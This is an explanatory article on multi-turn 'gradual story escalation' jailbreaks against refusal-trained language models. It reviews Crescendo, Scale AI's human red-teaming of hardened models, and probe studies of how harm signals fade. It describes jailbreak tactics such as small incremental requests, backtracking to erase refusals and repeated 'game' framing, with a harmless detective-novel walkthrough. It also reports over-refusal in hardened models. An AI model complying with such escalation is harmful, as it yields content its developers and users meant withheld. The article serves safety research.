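# Gradual story escalation against language models trained to refuse one-shot role-play

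## What is gradual story escalation?

Gradual story escalation is a technique that uses fiction to get forbidden answers from an AI chat model. The user starts a harmless story with the model and takes it a small step further with each message, until the story calls for something the model would refuse to write if asked for it at once. The technique is one kind of jailbreak, the general term for an input or conversation that gets a safety-trained model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Developers have learned to train models against fictional framings presented in a single message. Understanding whether that training also works when the story builds over several messages requires some background on how chat models read conversations and learn to refuse requests.

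### How a chat model reads a conversation

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It keeps no memory of the conversation between replies, so the software around it supplies the whole exchange again with each new user message, including the model's own earlier replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, gives an example in which a two-word greeting comes to 12 tokens of input. The next request repeats the greeting and the model's reply before adding a question, and comes to 30. OpenAI's *Conversation state* uses a knock-knock joke, whose third line would make no sense without the first two. Both companies can now store the exchange so that the programmer sends only the newest message, but OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input.

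A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The conversation history is all the earlier messages and replies. At the fifth turn, the model's input contains four earlier user messages and the model's four replies, followed by the new request. Those replies are just text in the input, and Anthropic lets programmers write them by hand in the model's place. In an ordinary chat, the model writes them, so the user doesn't have to, and escalation makes use of this.

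### Refusal training

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches the model to predict text from a very large body of writing. The model learns to refuse requests only later, during refusal training, for which developers combine several methods.

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is by demonstration. Developers collect harmful requests, write or generate a refusal for each, and train the model to imitate the refusals. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such dataset, which pairs each of about 5,000 harmful instructions with a refusal. The refusals tend to look alike. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) analysed 256 examples from an existing safety dataset and found that most of the refusals among them open with a stock phrase and then give a reason.

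Preference training works with pairs of replies instead. For a request x, the developer supplies a good reply g (usually a refusal or a safe answer) and a bad reply b (the harmful one). In the common version, direct preference optimisation, training pushes up the quantity

log [P(g | x) / P₀(g | x)] − log [P(b | x) / P₀(b | x)]

where P is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply after reading x, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start. The model thus becomes likelier to give the good reply, relative to the bad one, than it was before. The term to watch is x. It stands for everything the model has read before it answers, and in most refusal data it is one short request. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, point out that common objectives of this kind score whole replies to fixed prompts, while a model in use has to answer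 histories that it partly wrote itself.

In adversarial training, people or software try to make the current model fail, which is called red-teaming. The developer adds the failures to the training data with the correct responses attached, then repeats the process on the improved model.

Refusal data usually consists of single prompts, but there are exceptions. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic released a collection of human red-team conversations that, according to *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), contains 38,961 multi-turn dialogues. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists both role-play and gradual escalation among the techniques its red team used, and the team's findings went into the safety-tuning data.

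### A story in a single message

Suppose a publisher runs an assistant for readers of a detective novel and instructs it never to reveal the ending. When a reader asks who the murderer is, the assistant politely refuses. Another reader makes the same request using one-shot role-play framing, which wraps a request in a character, scene or story in a single message. This reader asks the assistant to speak as the victim's ghost and give evidence at the inquest.

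Placing a harmful request inside a role-play can make a model much less likely to refuse it. Developers train chat models to follow instructions and sometimes to play assigned characters well, and a role-play frame brings this training into conflict with the training to refuse. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured the effect in four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from two standard test sets and placed each in four different role-play frames. Without a frame, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and the test set. With a frame, the average refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

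Chowdhury and colleagues then wrote a harmless counterpart to every harmful request, on the same topic and in the same form, and compared the model's internal states for the two. The difference between those states is a rough measure of how strongly the model registers harm. In the cases on one test set where the frame had overturned a refusal, the difference kept 75–80% of its usual strength at the words of the request, but only 9–14% at the point where the reply begins. Where the model still refused despite the frame, 26–30% remained at that point. So the models still registered the request as harmful, but the signal had mostly faded by the point where it could affect the answer. When the researchers restored the missing difference by editing the internal states, refusal returned, in the best settings every time, although they had built and tested these particular edits on the same requests.

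The parts of a frame also reinforced one another. Adding a scenario to a set of output instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 percentage points, and adding a persona to both raised it by another 12.4. A detail that has little effect alone can have more when combined with others, and this may also apply to a story that grows one detail at a time.

The figures have two limitations. The frames were professional scenarios, such as a military intelligence briefing or a historical case analysis, and none was a novel. For three of the four models, the plain requests came with a short system message that the framed requests lacked, so the frame may not account for the whole drop.

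Developers have responded to one-shot framings by training models on them. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) treats a jailbreak as a failure of consistency, in which the model answers a bare request one way and the same request in an adversarial wrapper another way, so training should make the two answers agree. The later *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the same approach with 100 harmful prompts and their rewritten versions, and tests the model on 100 other prompts in the same format.

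*Disentangling Intent from Role* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) took the idea further for personas, the characters that a prompt asks a model to adopt. A search program generates new personas from the ones that have worked best against the model so far, and the model then trains against them. Part of the training uses preference pairs. Another part uses the model's response to the request without the persona, nearly always a refusal, as a fixed target, and penalises the model in proportion to how far its response with the persona departs from that target. The training also includes ordinary helpful examples to keep the model from refusing everything.

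Li and colleagues report that training greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful behaviours that the model produced, as judged by another model. On a test built from personas of a kind left out of training, average ASR fell from 60.1% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.2% to 5.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. On one of the benchmarks, the untrained Qwen model complied with 1.6% of bare requests and 77.3% of the same requests under a persona, and training lowered the second figure to 2.6%. Without the consistency penalty, average ASR still fell to 9.9% for Qwen and 7.2% for Llama, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training, including the persona examples.

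A side effect was some over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The Qwen model's refusal rate on harmless benchmarks rose from 5.4% to 9.1%, and the Llama model's rose from 12.8% to 17.9%. Scores for benign role-playing barely changed.

These two small models are well defended by 2024 standards. But in each of these tests, the model receives the persona and the request together, with no story built up beforehand.

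### Crescendo and the small step

The best-known relative of gradual story escalation is Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The user starts with something harmless that is related to the real goal. Each later message asks for slightly more by referring to what the model has just written, so the user hardly ever has to name what they want. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. A filter that checks the user's messages would find little to flag in any of them.

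Gradual story escalation differs from repeatedly rewording the same question. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, an overview of red-teaming, base the distinction on the conversation history. In some methods, the tester rewrites a single prompt over many attempts and keeps a record of them outside the conversation. Crescendo instead relies on a conversation that the target model has read and helped write.

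Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand on seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and LLaMA-3 70b. They set ten tasks for each model and made at most four attempts per task. The model produced the material in 69 of the 70 model-task combinations, though a separate filter caught the output afterwards in two of those. In most attempts they also used backtracking. When the model refused, they edited the message and sent it again, which kept the refusal out of the conversation history. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the results are now historical.

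The success rate of an automated version, in which GPT-4 both wrote the messages and judged the replies, depended heavily on how successes were counted. It was tested against GPT-4 on 50 harmful tasks, with ten separate runs per task. It succeeded in 56.2% of runs, but in 98% of tasks when one success in ten runs was enough. A rival method that kept rewriting a single prompt reached 40% and 76% on the same two measures. Any claim that a model resists an attack therefore needs to include the attempt budget, meaning the number of turns, retries and restarts the tester could use before a behaviour counted as resisted.

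One small experiment in the paper suggests why the steps matter. It used a three-turn conversation meant to get LLaMA-2 70b to write a paragraph containing a swear word. Russinovich and colleagues compared the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I cannot". With both earlier turns in place, the last message succeeded with a probability of 99.9%. Without the first turn, that fell to 17.3%. When the last message named the swear word instead of relying on the model's earlier text to identify it, the probability fell below 1%, even with both earlier turns in place. This is one conversation with one old model, and the first word of a reply is a crude measure of what follows, but the differences are large.

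Little of the Crescendo evidence concerns fiction. Three of the paper's 15 tasks ask for a story or a scene, and two of those were included in the hand-run tests. Most of the others ask for articles, posts or instructions. The paper is good evidence that small steps worked on the models of 2024, but it does not isolate the effect of using a story. There are hints that a story may add something, since *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that dark narratives gradually changed models' emotional tone and moral positioning without any explicit harmful request. However, that work measured how the models were influenced by what they had read, and did not escalate towards a request they would refuse.

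### A harmless example in five turns

In an example of the fictional version, the publisher's assistant knows the ending of a novel set in a country house with eight suspects, and the user never asks about the ending.

In the first turn, the user proposes writing an extra scene together, set in the kitchen on the morning after the murder, with the cook and a young constable. The assistant writes about steam, teacups and small talk. In the second turn, the user asks for the cook to seem uneasy, and the assistant has her drop a cup. All eight suspects remain possible. In the third, the user has the constable ask what kept her awake. The assistant has to give her an answer, so she says she heard a step on the back stairs, which only the four guests in the east wing use. In the fourth, the constable asks what kind of step it was. The cook says it was uneven, which narrows the suspects to the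 two guests who walk with a stick. She adds that she would know it anywhere, then breaks off. In the fifth turn, the user asks only that the cook finish her sentence, and the assistant has her name the guest.

Eight suspects remain after each of the first two turns, then four, two and one after the next three. No single message eliminates more than half of the remaining suspects, while the direct question, which the assistant refuses, would have eliminated seven at once. Each request also has an ordinary literary reason. For example, a nervous witness needs something to be nervous about. Yet the conversation began with a request for kitchen chatter, and the last message obtained exactly what the publisher had forbidden. That message doesn't mention a murder or an ending, so a filter that checked only that message would have no grounds to block it.

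It is also hard to say when the assistant failed. A judge that looks for the murderer's name will place the failure at turn five, while one that checks whether the assistant has given away any part of the ending will place it at turn three, when the detail about the back stairs ruled out half the household as suspects. This is why researchers speak of a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of turns, which is judged safe or unsafe as a unit.

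The example simplifies in one respect. The rule here is an instruction from the publisher, whereas refusal training builds the rule into the model.

### What a one-shot test leaves open

Experience with long conversations gives some reason to treat them separately from short ones. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which discusses users in distress rather than fiction, acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described new training to recognize risk that emerges over many messages, and reported that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*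 (2026) concludes more generally that alignment that withstands isolated queries can collapse over several coordinated turns.

Models sometimes refuse more as a dialogue gets longer, which suggests that length alone does not wear down refusal. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona were initially more willing to answer unsafe queries than models without one, but refused more of them as the dialogue went on. In dialogues that centred on the persona, they also refused more harmless queries over time.

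Suppose the publisher has tried every one-shot framing its staff can think of, from the ghost at the inquest to the murderer's diary, and the assistant has refused them all. This result doesn't show how the assistant will respond at turn five. The assistant may withhold the murderer's name whatever surrounds the request, or it may only have learned to recognize messages that ask for something forbidden under a fictional framing. Either model would get the same score, because the two behave differently only on inputs the test did not include. One such input is a request to let the cook finish her sentence, at the end of a scene that the assistant largely wrote itself.

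## Do hardened models hold against people who take several turns?

A publisher who wants to know how its assistant behaves at turn five can hire people to find out. In the summer of 2024, the company Scale AI did something similar with four models that researchers had specially hardened against jailbreaks. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, reported that experienced testers succeeded on between 52% and 88% of the harmful tasks, depending on the model. Automated attacks that used a single message had managed 10% or less on three of the four. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who trained models against personas.)

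The models were small and are now more than two years old, so the figures are out of date. The study is still relevant to story-based attacks because its testers recorded how well fiction worked.

### Four ways of hardening a model

Each of the four defences builds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already had ordinary refusal training.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes circuit breakers, which the study labels RR for "representation rerouting", as training that alters the model's internal states behind a harmful reply. A simpler defence would only detect those states and stop the model. The trained model often produces gibberish when it starts a harmful reply. CYGNET, a closed model from Gray Swan AI, also uses circuit breaking, and its public chat page ends the conversation as soon as a circuit breaker is triggered.

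Latent adversarial training (LAT) also acts on the model's internal states. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), an attack program disturbs these states during training, within a fixed limit, to push the model towards a harmful answer. The model learns to give the safe answer anyway.

After ordinary refusal training, models often refuse in the first few words of a reply or not at all. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) addresses this with DERTA, a method that puts the beginning of a harmful reply into the training examples and teaches the model to break off and refuse from there. After this training, 22.3% of the responses from a larger Llama model contained refusal words beyond the 30th token. DERTA teaches a model to refuse late in a single reply, which is a different skill from refusing after several turns of conversation.

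Li and colleagues deliberately chose defences that did not target any particular attack. So none of the four had training aimed at role-play, unlike the persona-trained models in *Disentangling Intent from Role*. The team also ran the models without separate input or output filters.

### How the test worked

The tasks came from *HarmBench* (2024), a public framework for comparing attacks and defences. Li and colleagues used 240 of its harmful behaviours and left out the copyright questions. Misinformation, illegal activities and cybercrime made up about two thirds of the set.

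The testers worked through a chat window, much as an ordinary user would. They could not see the model's probabilities, edit its earlier replies or write the start of its next one. They could choose one of three settings for how random the replies were. Nearly all had already tested at least three leading models before those models were released. At least six testers tested each defence.

For each behaviour, one tester had 30 minutes for an attempt. If it succeeded only in part, a second tester started over without seeing the first tester's work. A reviewer then checked any attempt that the tester rated a full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester started over, and a second reviewer judged the result. GPT-4o then judged every attempt the reviewers had approved, and an attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4o also rated it one.

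GPT-4o's final check lowered the scores somewhat, because it accepted between 88% and 94% of the successes that human reviewers had approved. Without that check, the score for circuit breakers would have been about 58% instead of 51.7%.

For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the three open defences, at their default settings. Each attack searches for a single message that works. Four used only the model's output, and two also used its weights, which the human testers never saw. An "ensemble" score counts a behaviour as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

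### What the testers achieved

| Defence | People, with several turns allowed | Best single automated attack | Ensemble of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (RR) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% (quoted) | 0.0% (quoted) |

With 240 behaviours, chance could move the human figures by about six percentage points either way, so it cannot explain gaps of 20 to 65 points. But two of the models are weaker evidence that people can defeat hardened models. DERTA had already failed on two thirds of the behaviours under single-message attacks, so it was never well hardened against them. The zeros for CYGNET come from the circuit-breaker paper, which may have used a different system prompt, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human score. That leaves circuit breakers and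 LAT as the clearest cases of a model that withstood the automated attacks but failed against people.

CYGNET's human figure also depends on which behaviours are counted. The testers reached the model through its programming interface, where a conversation could continue after the breaker had tripped. Li and colleagues counted only the 169 behaviours that testers obtained before the breaker tripped. Including the 17 obtained only afterwards would raise the figure to 77.5%.

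Automated scores were a poor guide to which model people would find harder to break. CYGNET looked stronger than the open circuit-breaker model on automated attacks, yet people broke it more often. Of the four models, people succeeded least often against circuit breakers, but their successful attempts took 13.9 minutes on average, compared with 17.3 minutes against LAT.

Of the successful attempts across the four defences, 91.62% took more than one turn.

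A smaller experiment used a fifth model, from which Li and colleagues had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge by a method called unlearning. It had 43 questions and looser rules, with no time limit per question and 240 hours of testing in all. People's success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than the automated ensemble's, but lower than on any of the other four models. Because the rules differed, the results can't be compared directly with those for the other models.

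### The published conversations

Li and colleagues released 537 of the successful conversations as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. It contains 2,912 prompts, an average of 5.4 per conversation, along with the time taken, the tester's notes and a label for the main tactic. They removed the model's replies and many of the conversations on sensitive subjects.

The dataset contains only successes, so other researchers cannot use it to tell how often a tactic failed. It also leaves out the model's replies, so anyone who sends the same user messages to another model will produce a different conversation from the one in which those messages first worked.

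The tactic labels are also a poor fit for gradual story escalation. There are seven:

- direct request
- echoing, in which the user asks the model to repeat or build on a harmful statement
- injection, in which the user dictates particular content for the reply
- obfuscation, which buries the request in other material
- output format
- request framing, which covers fiction and role-play as well as urgency and emotional appeals
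- hidden intention streamline, a series of turns that look harmless in isolation but add up to a harmful request

Li and colleagues liken the last of these to Crescendo. Testers had to choose one label per conversation, but an escalating story is both a fictional frame and a series of harmless-looking turns. One tester might have labeled the scene between the cook and the constable "request framing", and another might have labeled it "hidden intention streamline". So a count of the labels would not show how many of the 537 conversations were stories that grew step by step.

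### What the testers thought of fiction

After the test, Li and colleagues asked the testers what had worked against each model. Answering was optional, and the comments are anonymous impressions, with no count of how many testers shared each view. Still, they are the part of the study most directly relevant to fiction.

Several testers found fiction less useful than usual. One who worked on DERTA called it "usually a major go-to" but far less effective here. Another found LAT more resistant to fiction than other models, and there is a similar comment about CYGNET. One tester described a model labelled "RR (virology)" as almost immune to fiction. That label may be a mistake for the unlearned model, since virology was part of the biology experiment.

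Others disagreed. One tester reported that fiction worked pretty well in general against DERTA, and at least two relied on it against LAT, one with a lot of success. The tester who called CYGNET less susceptible to fiction also reported that asking it to play certain characters had produced some failures. Testers may disagree partly because the study defines fictional framing broadly, to include narrated stories, hypothetical questions and invented personas.

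Comments on step-by-step approaches were mixed too. At least one tester used hidden intention streamline successfully against circuit breakers. Another, testing CYGNET, described leading up to the harmful question with harmless ones. This tester thought the model was more likely to discuss harmful material "once it has already done so on its own terms", which is close to the foot-in-the-door effect that Russinovich and colleagues had in mind for Crescendo. But a third tester found that CYGNET seemed to detect this tactic, which had worked well against DERTA.

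One tester described the unlearned model as very strong against fictional framing and weaker, though still moderately robust, against cumulative multi-turn attacks. That is what one would expect if resistance to fictional framing did not carry over to longer conversations. But this is one person's impression, and the model's developers had tried to remove knowledge from it. Fictional framing may have had little effect because the model no longer had the facts to reveal, even if refusal played no part.

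Fiction can also extend over several turns without escalating. Each time the model refused, one tester on DERTA explained again that the request was part of a game, and found that this could get the model to comply. The tester kept the same frame throughout and overcame the refusals through persistence.

Models differed in how they behaved after a refusal. With circuit breakers, a single gibberish reply made the rest of the conversation unusable, so testers had to go back to an earlier point or start again. It was also hard to get LAT to comply once it had refused. Going back removes the refusal from the conversation history, as backtracking did in Crescendo. The success rates don't show how often testers did this.

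Many comments were complaints about over-refusal. CYGNET declined to discuss simple, harmless subjects. LAT sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after refusing a harmful one. A tester who asked one of the gibberish-prone models what doctors do said the answer turned into gibberish when it reached a word such as "disease". One tester wrote that all the models were too safe and that, as a user, they would look for something else.

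These complaints suggest another possible explanation for the resistance to fiction. A model that refuses many requests will also refuse many stories, even if it has learned nothing about stories. The study gives no refusal rates for harmless requests, so readers can't tell whether a model recognizes harmful requests framed as fiction or just refuses too much in general.

### Was it the turns?

The two sides of the comparison differed in much more than the number of turns, so the results cannot establish that hardening works against single messages but fails against conversations.

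One of the paper's anonymous peer reviewers made this objection. The reviewer pointed out that the human condition had "two variables changed", because people wrote the attacks and could also use several turns. The reviewer asked for a condition in which people could send only one message, which Li and colleagues had already suggested as future work. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) reprint the review in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*.

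The testers could also send as many messages as they liked in half an hour, vary the model's randomness and start again after a refusal, and up to three of them might try the same behaviour. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn attack may score higher than another because it had a larger search budget. The ensemble had its own advantages, since it pooled six methods, two of which had access to the model's weights.

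The finding that 91.62% of successes took more than one turn describes how people chose to work and doesn't show that they needed the extra turns. Nobody asked them to use as few as possible. Some of the extra turns were persistence, like the tester's repeated appeals to a game, and others were preparation, such as giving the model a text to work on. A request that succeeded at turn four might have succeeded at turn one with better wording.

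In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) condensed conversations from the dataset into single messages, which often worked as well as the originals or better on other models, including GPT-4o. At least some of the conversations' effect therefore came from their content rather than from being spread over several turns. The researchers did not test the condensed versions on the four hardened models.

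The study also lacks a baseline, as an AI-written review in the same collection noted. Li and colleagues did not run the human test on the undefended Llama model. If people had broken it on 95% of the behaviours, the circuit breakers' 51.7% would be a large improvement and DERTA's 87.9% a small one. One tester thought LAT was only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, but the study has no figure to check that against.

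### Later tests

Later work suggests that the automated side of the comparison was weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each one. Against circuit breakers, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, scoring each text it produced by how the target responded. Its attack success rate on HarmBench tasks was 100%, compared with 8.3% for the six programs in the Scale study combined.

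The attack searched for a prompt that worked and did not depend on building up a conversation, so the circuit-breaker model was already vulnerable to one-shot attacks that the older programs had failed to find. The gap between 8.3% and 51.7% therefore partly reflects how weak the automated attacks were. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) had already reached 100% too, but by directly manipulating the numerical form of the input, which no chat user can do.

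Another of the 12 defences adds optimised protective text to the prompt. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time. The example that Nasr and colleagues print uses a fictional framing in a single message, without building up a story.

The same paper compared people with a search program, in a competition with more than 500 participants. The task was prompt injection, or hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works for someone else. The results show how much a human score depends on how many people contribute to it, although the task involved neither fiction nor refusal of the kind discussed here. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both sides attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the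 program.

The Scale study pooled far fewer people, at most three per behaviour, but its scores still reflect what a small team could do, not the odds that one determined user would succeed.

Neither study tested a model trained on fictional framings. A direct test would compare a persona-trained model with the same model before that training, using the same testers, time and tasks for both. Each tester would try to elicit some behaviours with a single message and others through a conversation. Suppose training cut the testers' success rate from 60% to 5% for single messages, but only from 80% to 60% for conversations. Training would then have prevented more than nine tenths of the successful single-message attacks but only a quarter of the successful conversational ones, and the testers' skill could not explain the difference.

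## What does the model register as the conversation builds?

Success rates show how often a model failed to refuse, but not why. An escalating story may work because the model doesn't register the harm, or because it does and answers anyway. In the first case, developers would have to train the model to detect where a story is heading, and in the second, to refuse based on what it already detects. With open models, researchers can try to tell the two cases apart by examining the values the model computes as it reads.

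### Representations and probes

A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B) and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The list at a given layer is the token's internal representation, and it reflects the earlier text as well as the token itself. For example, "bank" has a different representation after "river" than after "savings". In chat models of this kind, later text can't change the representation of an earlier token.

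The numbers mean nothing to a human reader, so researchers compare groups of texts. They run harmful and harmless requests through the model, average the representations of each group at a chosen token, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Researchers call the result, v, a direction. A new request whose representation lies far along v resembles the harmful group. A probe serves a similar purpose. It is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled representations to predict the labels of new ones.

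A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal state while it runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used steering to separate two signals that earlier work had often treated as one. It found a harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal signal at the formatting tokens that follow.

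The online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* describes the main test. The researchers gave the model a harmless request, then asked whether that request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". When they steered it along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed to "Certainly". When they steered it along the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed "No", even though the same steering could make the model refuse harmless requests. A model can therefore comply despite a strong harm signal, or refuse with hardly any. Saying that a model "registers" harm means only that this signal is present.

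### The same reply with more history

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft looked for the harm signal during Crescendo. The team included two of Crescendo's three inventors. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it hardened with circuit breakers, the defence that Scale AI's testers had found hardest to break of the four they tried.

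The first test measured how often the attack worked, using one model to write the messages and another to judge the replies. Each attempt allowed at most ten turns and ten backtracks. Across ten harmful objectives, Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the ordinary model and 54.2% against the hardened one. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks that were not in the model's training. The attacks, tasks and judges all differed, so the 54.2% and 3.8% figures are only roughly comparable.

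Success rates also varied widely between objectives, which the averages obscure. On the hardened model, they ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%. The team ran 20 attempts per objective, but no whole number of successes out of 20 gives 7.1%, so the count must exclude some attempts. Only one of the ten objectives asked for a story, so the results are mainly evidence about escalation in general. That objective had the highest success rate on both models, but a single objective can't show whether the story form or the topic made the difference.

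The automated judge's verdicts did not always match the team's definition of success, so the researchers carried out five attacks by hand for the internal analysis. All their findings about representations come from those five conversations.

Each model had its own probe, which was trained on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 ordinary exchanges from the two datasets used for the circuit breakers. Each example was a single request and its reply, and the probe classified the reply token by token. On held-out examples, the probes were 99.7% accurate for the ordinary model and 99.9% accurate for the hardened one.

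Those accuracies are less impressive than they look, because circuit-breaker training had, by design, pushed the two datasets apart inside the hardened model, and the probe read the layer where that training took place. The paper also describes randomly splitting a dataset of individual tokens. If the split was done that way, tokens from the same reply could appear in both the training and the test data, which would make the test easier.

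The main experiment varied how much of the conversation the model could see. The researchers took a finished attack of n turns, kept its final reply word for word, and fed that reply back to the model with only the last k turns. The input ranged from the last user message and the reply (k = 1) to the whole conversation (k = n). Because the words of the reply stayed the same, any change in the model's representations of it had to come from the history.

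In the detective-novel example, the fixed reply would be the cook naming the guest. At k = 1, the model's input would contain only the request to let the cook finish her sentence, followed by the fixed reply. At k = 2, it would also include the exchange about the uneven step, and at k = 5 it would include the whole scene, beginning with the teacups.

As k increased, the probes in both models tended to classify fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The sharpest fall usually came between one turn and two. A conversation about firearms was the exception, perhaps because it was unlike the harmful examples in the circuit-breaker dataset. With the full history, the final replies looked more like harmless text than harmful text. When the researchers replaced the history with a direct request for the same material, the share of tokens classified as harmful consistently rose.

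Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model complies because no single message is openly harmful, which keeps the model's representations in a harmless region. Each new message builds on the previous reply without leaving that region. By the last turn, the conversation contains everything the model needs for a harmful answer, and the model still represents that answer as harmless. This would explain why circuit breakers fail, since they act on representations that resemble the harmful training examples. But the team measured only the final reply, with different amounts of the preceding conversation included, so the turn-by-turn part of the explanation is a conjecture.

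### Do the model's own words lower its guard?

The foot-in-the-door comparison suggests a model becomes easier to persuade because of what it has already written. To test this, Bullwinkel and colleagues left the user's messages visible but masked the model's earlier replies, so the tokens of the final reply could not draw on them. If the earlier replies were making the final one look harmless, hiding them should have made it look harmful again.

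In some conversations, masking raised the share of tokens that the probe called harmful. In others it made much less difference, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages mainly determined the probe's results there. Putting the whole history into a single user message hardly changed the results, so the labels that mark who wrote what seem to matter little.

Even where masking had an effect, the cause is uncertain, because masking removes both the content of the earlier replies and the fact that the model wrote them. Without the cook's earlier lines, the final name would lose most of its context, no matter who had written those lines.

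### What else could the probe be detecting?

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that their probes may have picked up something other than harmfulness. They trained the probes on single exchanges, and a reply at the end of a long conversation differs from those in many ways. A probe with only two labels has to assign one of them even to unfamiliar text, and that label may be "harmless". A low harm score could therefore mean only that the text was unlike the training data.

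The study's four conditions did not include a control that places the same harmful reply after several turns of unrelated small talk. If the reply's harm score fell there too, the cause would be the long history rather than the careful escalation.

Probes often fail on unfamiliar data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes meant to detect malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training examples, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, which suggests that they had learned superficial patterns.

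The meaning of a direction can also change within a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to tell true answers from false ones, using basic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored the false answers as true and the true ones as false. A similar probe for ethical questions also flipped.

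The researchers then retrained the factuality probe to handle opposite day and replayed longer conversations in which the model took on a role. In one, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but its scores reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The probe's scores had therefore followed the model's role rather than the facts.

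The representations moved far less after openly presented fiction, where the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one, than after role-play. This may matter for story escalation, because a user can either ask for a scene about a cook or ask the model to speak as the cook throughout. But the probe measured factuality, and none of the stories escalated towards a forbidden request, so the result is only weak evidence about refusal.

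### Where one-shot role-play weakens the signal

The closest evidence on one-shot role-play comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, whose frames overturned most refusals. Their alignment scores measure how much of the usual difference between a harmful request and its harmless counterpart remains once the frame is added.

Let r be the average difference between the harmful and harmless representations when the requests are plain, and d the same difference when both requests are framed. The score is

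score = (d · r) / (r · r)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A score near 1 means that the framed difference is about as strong as the plain one in the same direction. A score near 0 means that little of it remains in that direction.

Suppose each representation had only two numbers and the plain difference was (4, 0). A framed difference of (3, 1) would score 12/16, or 0.75, and one of (0.4, 1) would score 1.6/16, or 0.1. The second number in the framed difference would not affect the score, because the second number in the plain difference is 0.

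The researchers measured the score on the words of the request and at the start of the reply, on the short run of formatting tokens just before the model starts writing. They included only requests that the model refused when asked plainly, without the frame. On the first test set, requests where the frame had overturned the refusal scored 0.75–0.80 at the request and 0.09–0.14 at the start of the reply. On the second, they scored 0.79–0.85 and 0.17–0.25. On the second set too, requests that the model still refused scored higher at the start of the reply than those where the frame had overturned the refusal.

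A low score can mean that the difference has shrunk, changed direction, or both. In Llama-3.1-8B, on the first test set, the difference at the request kept 99% of its usual size and most of its direction. At the start of the reply, it had shrunk to 29%, and its direction had changed more.

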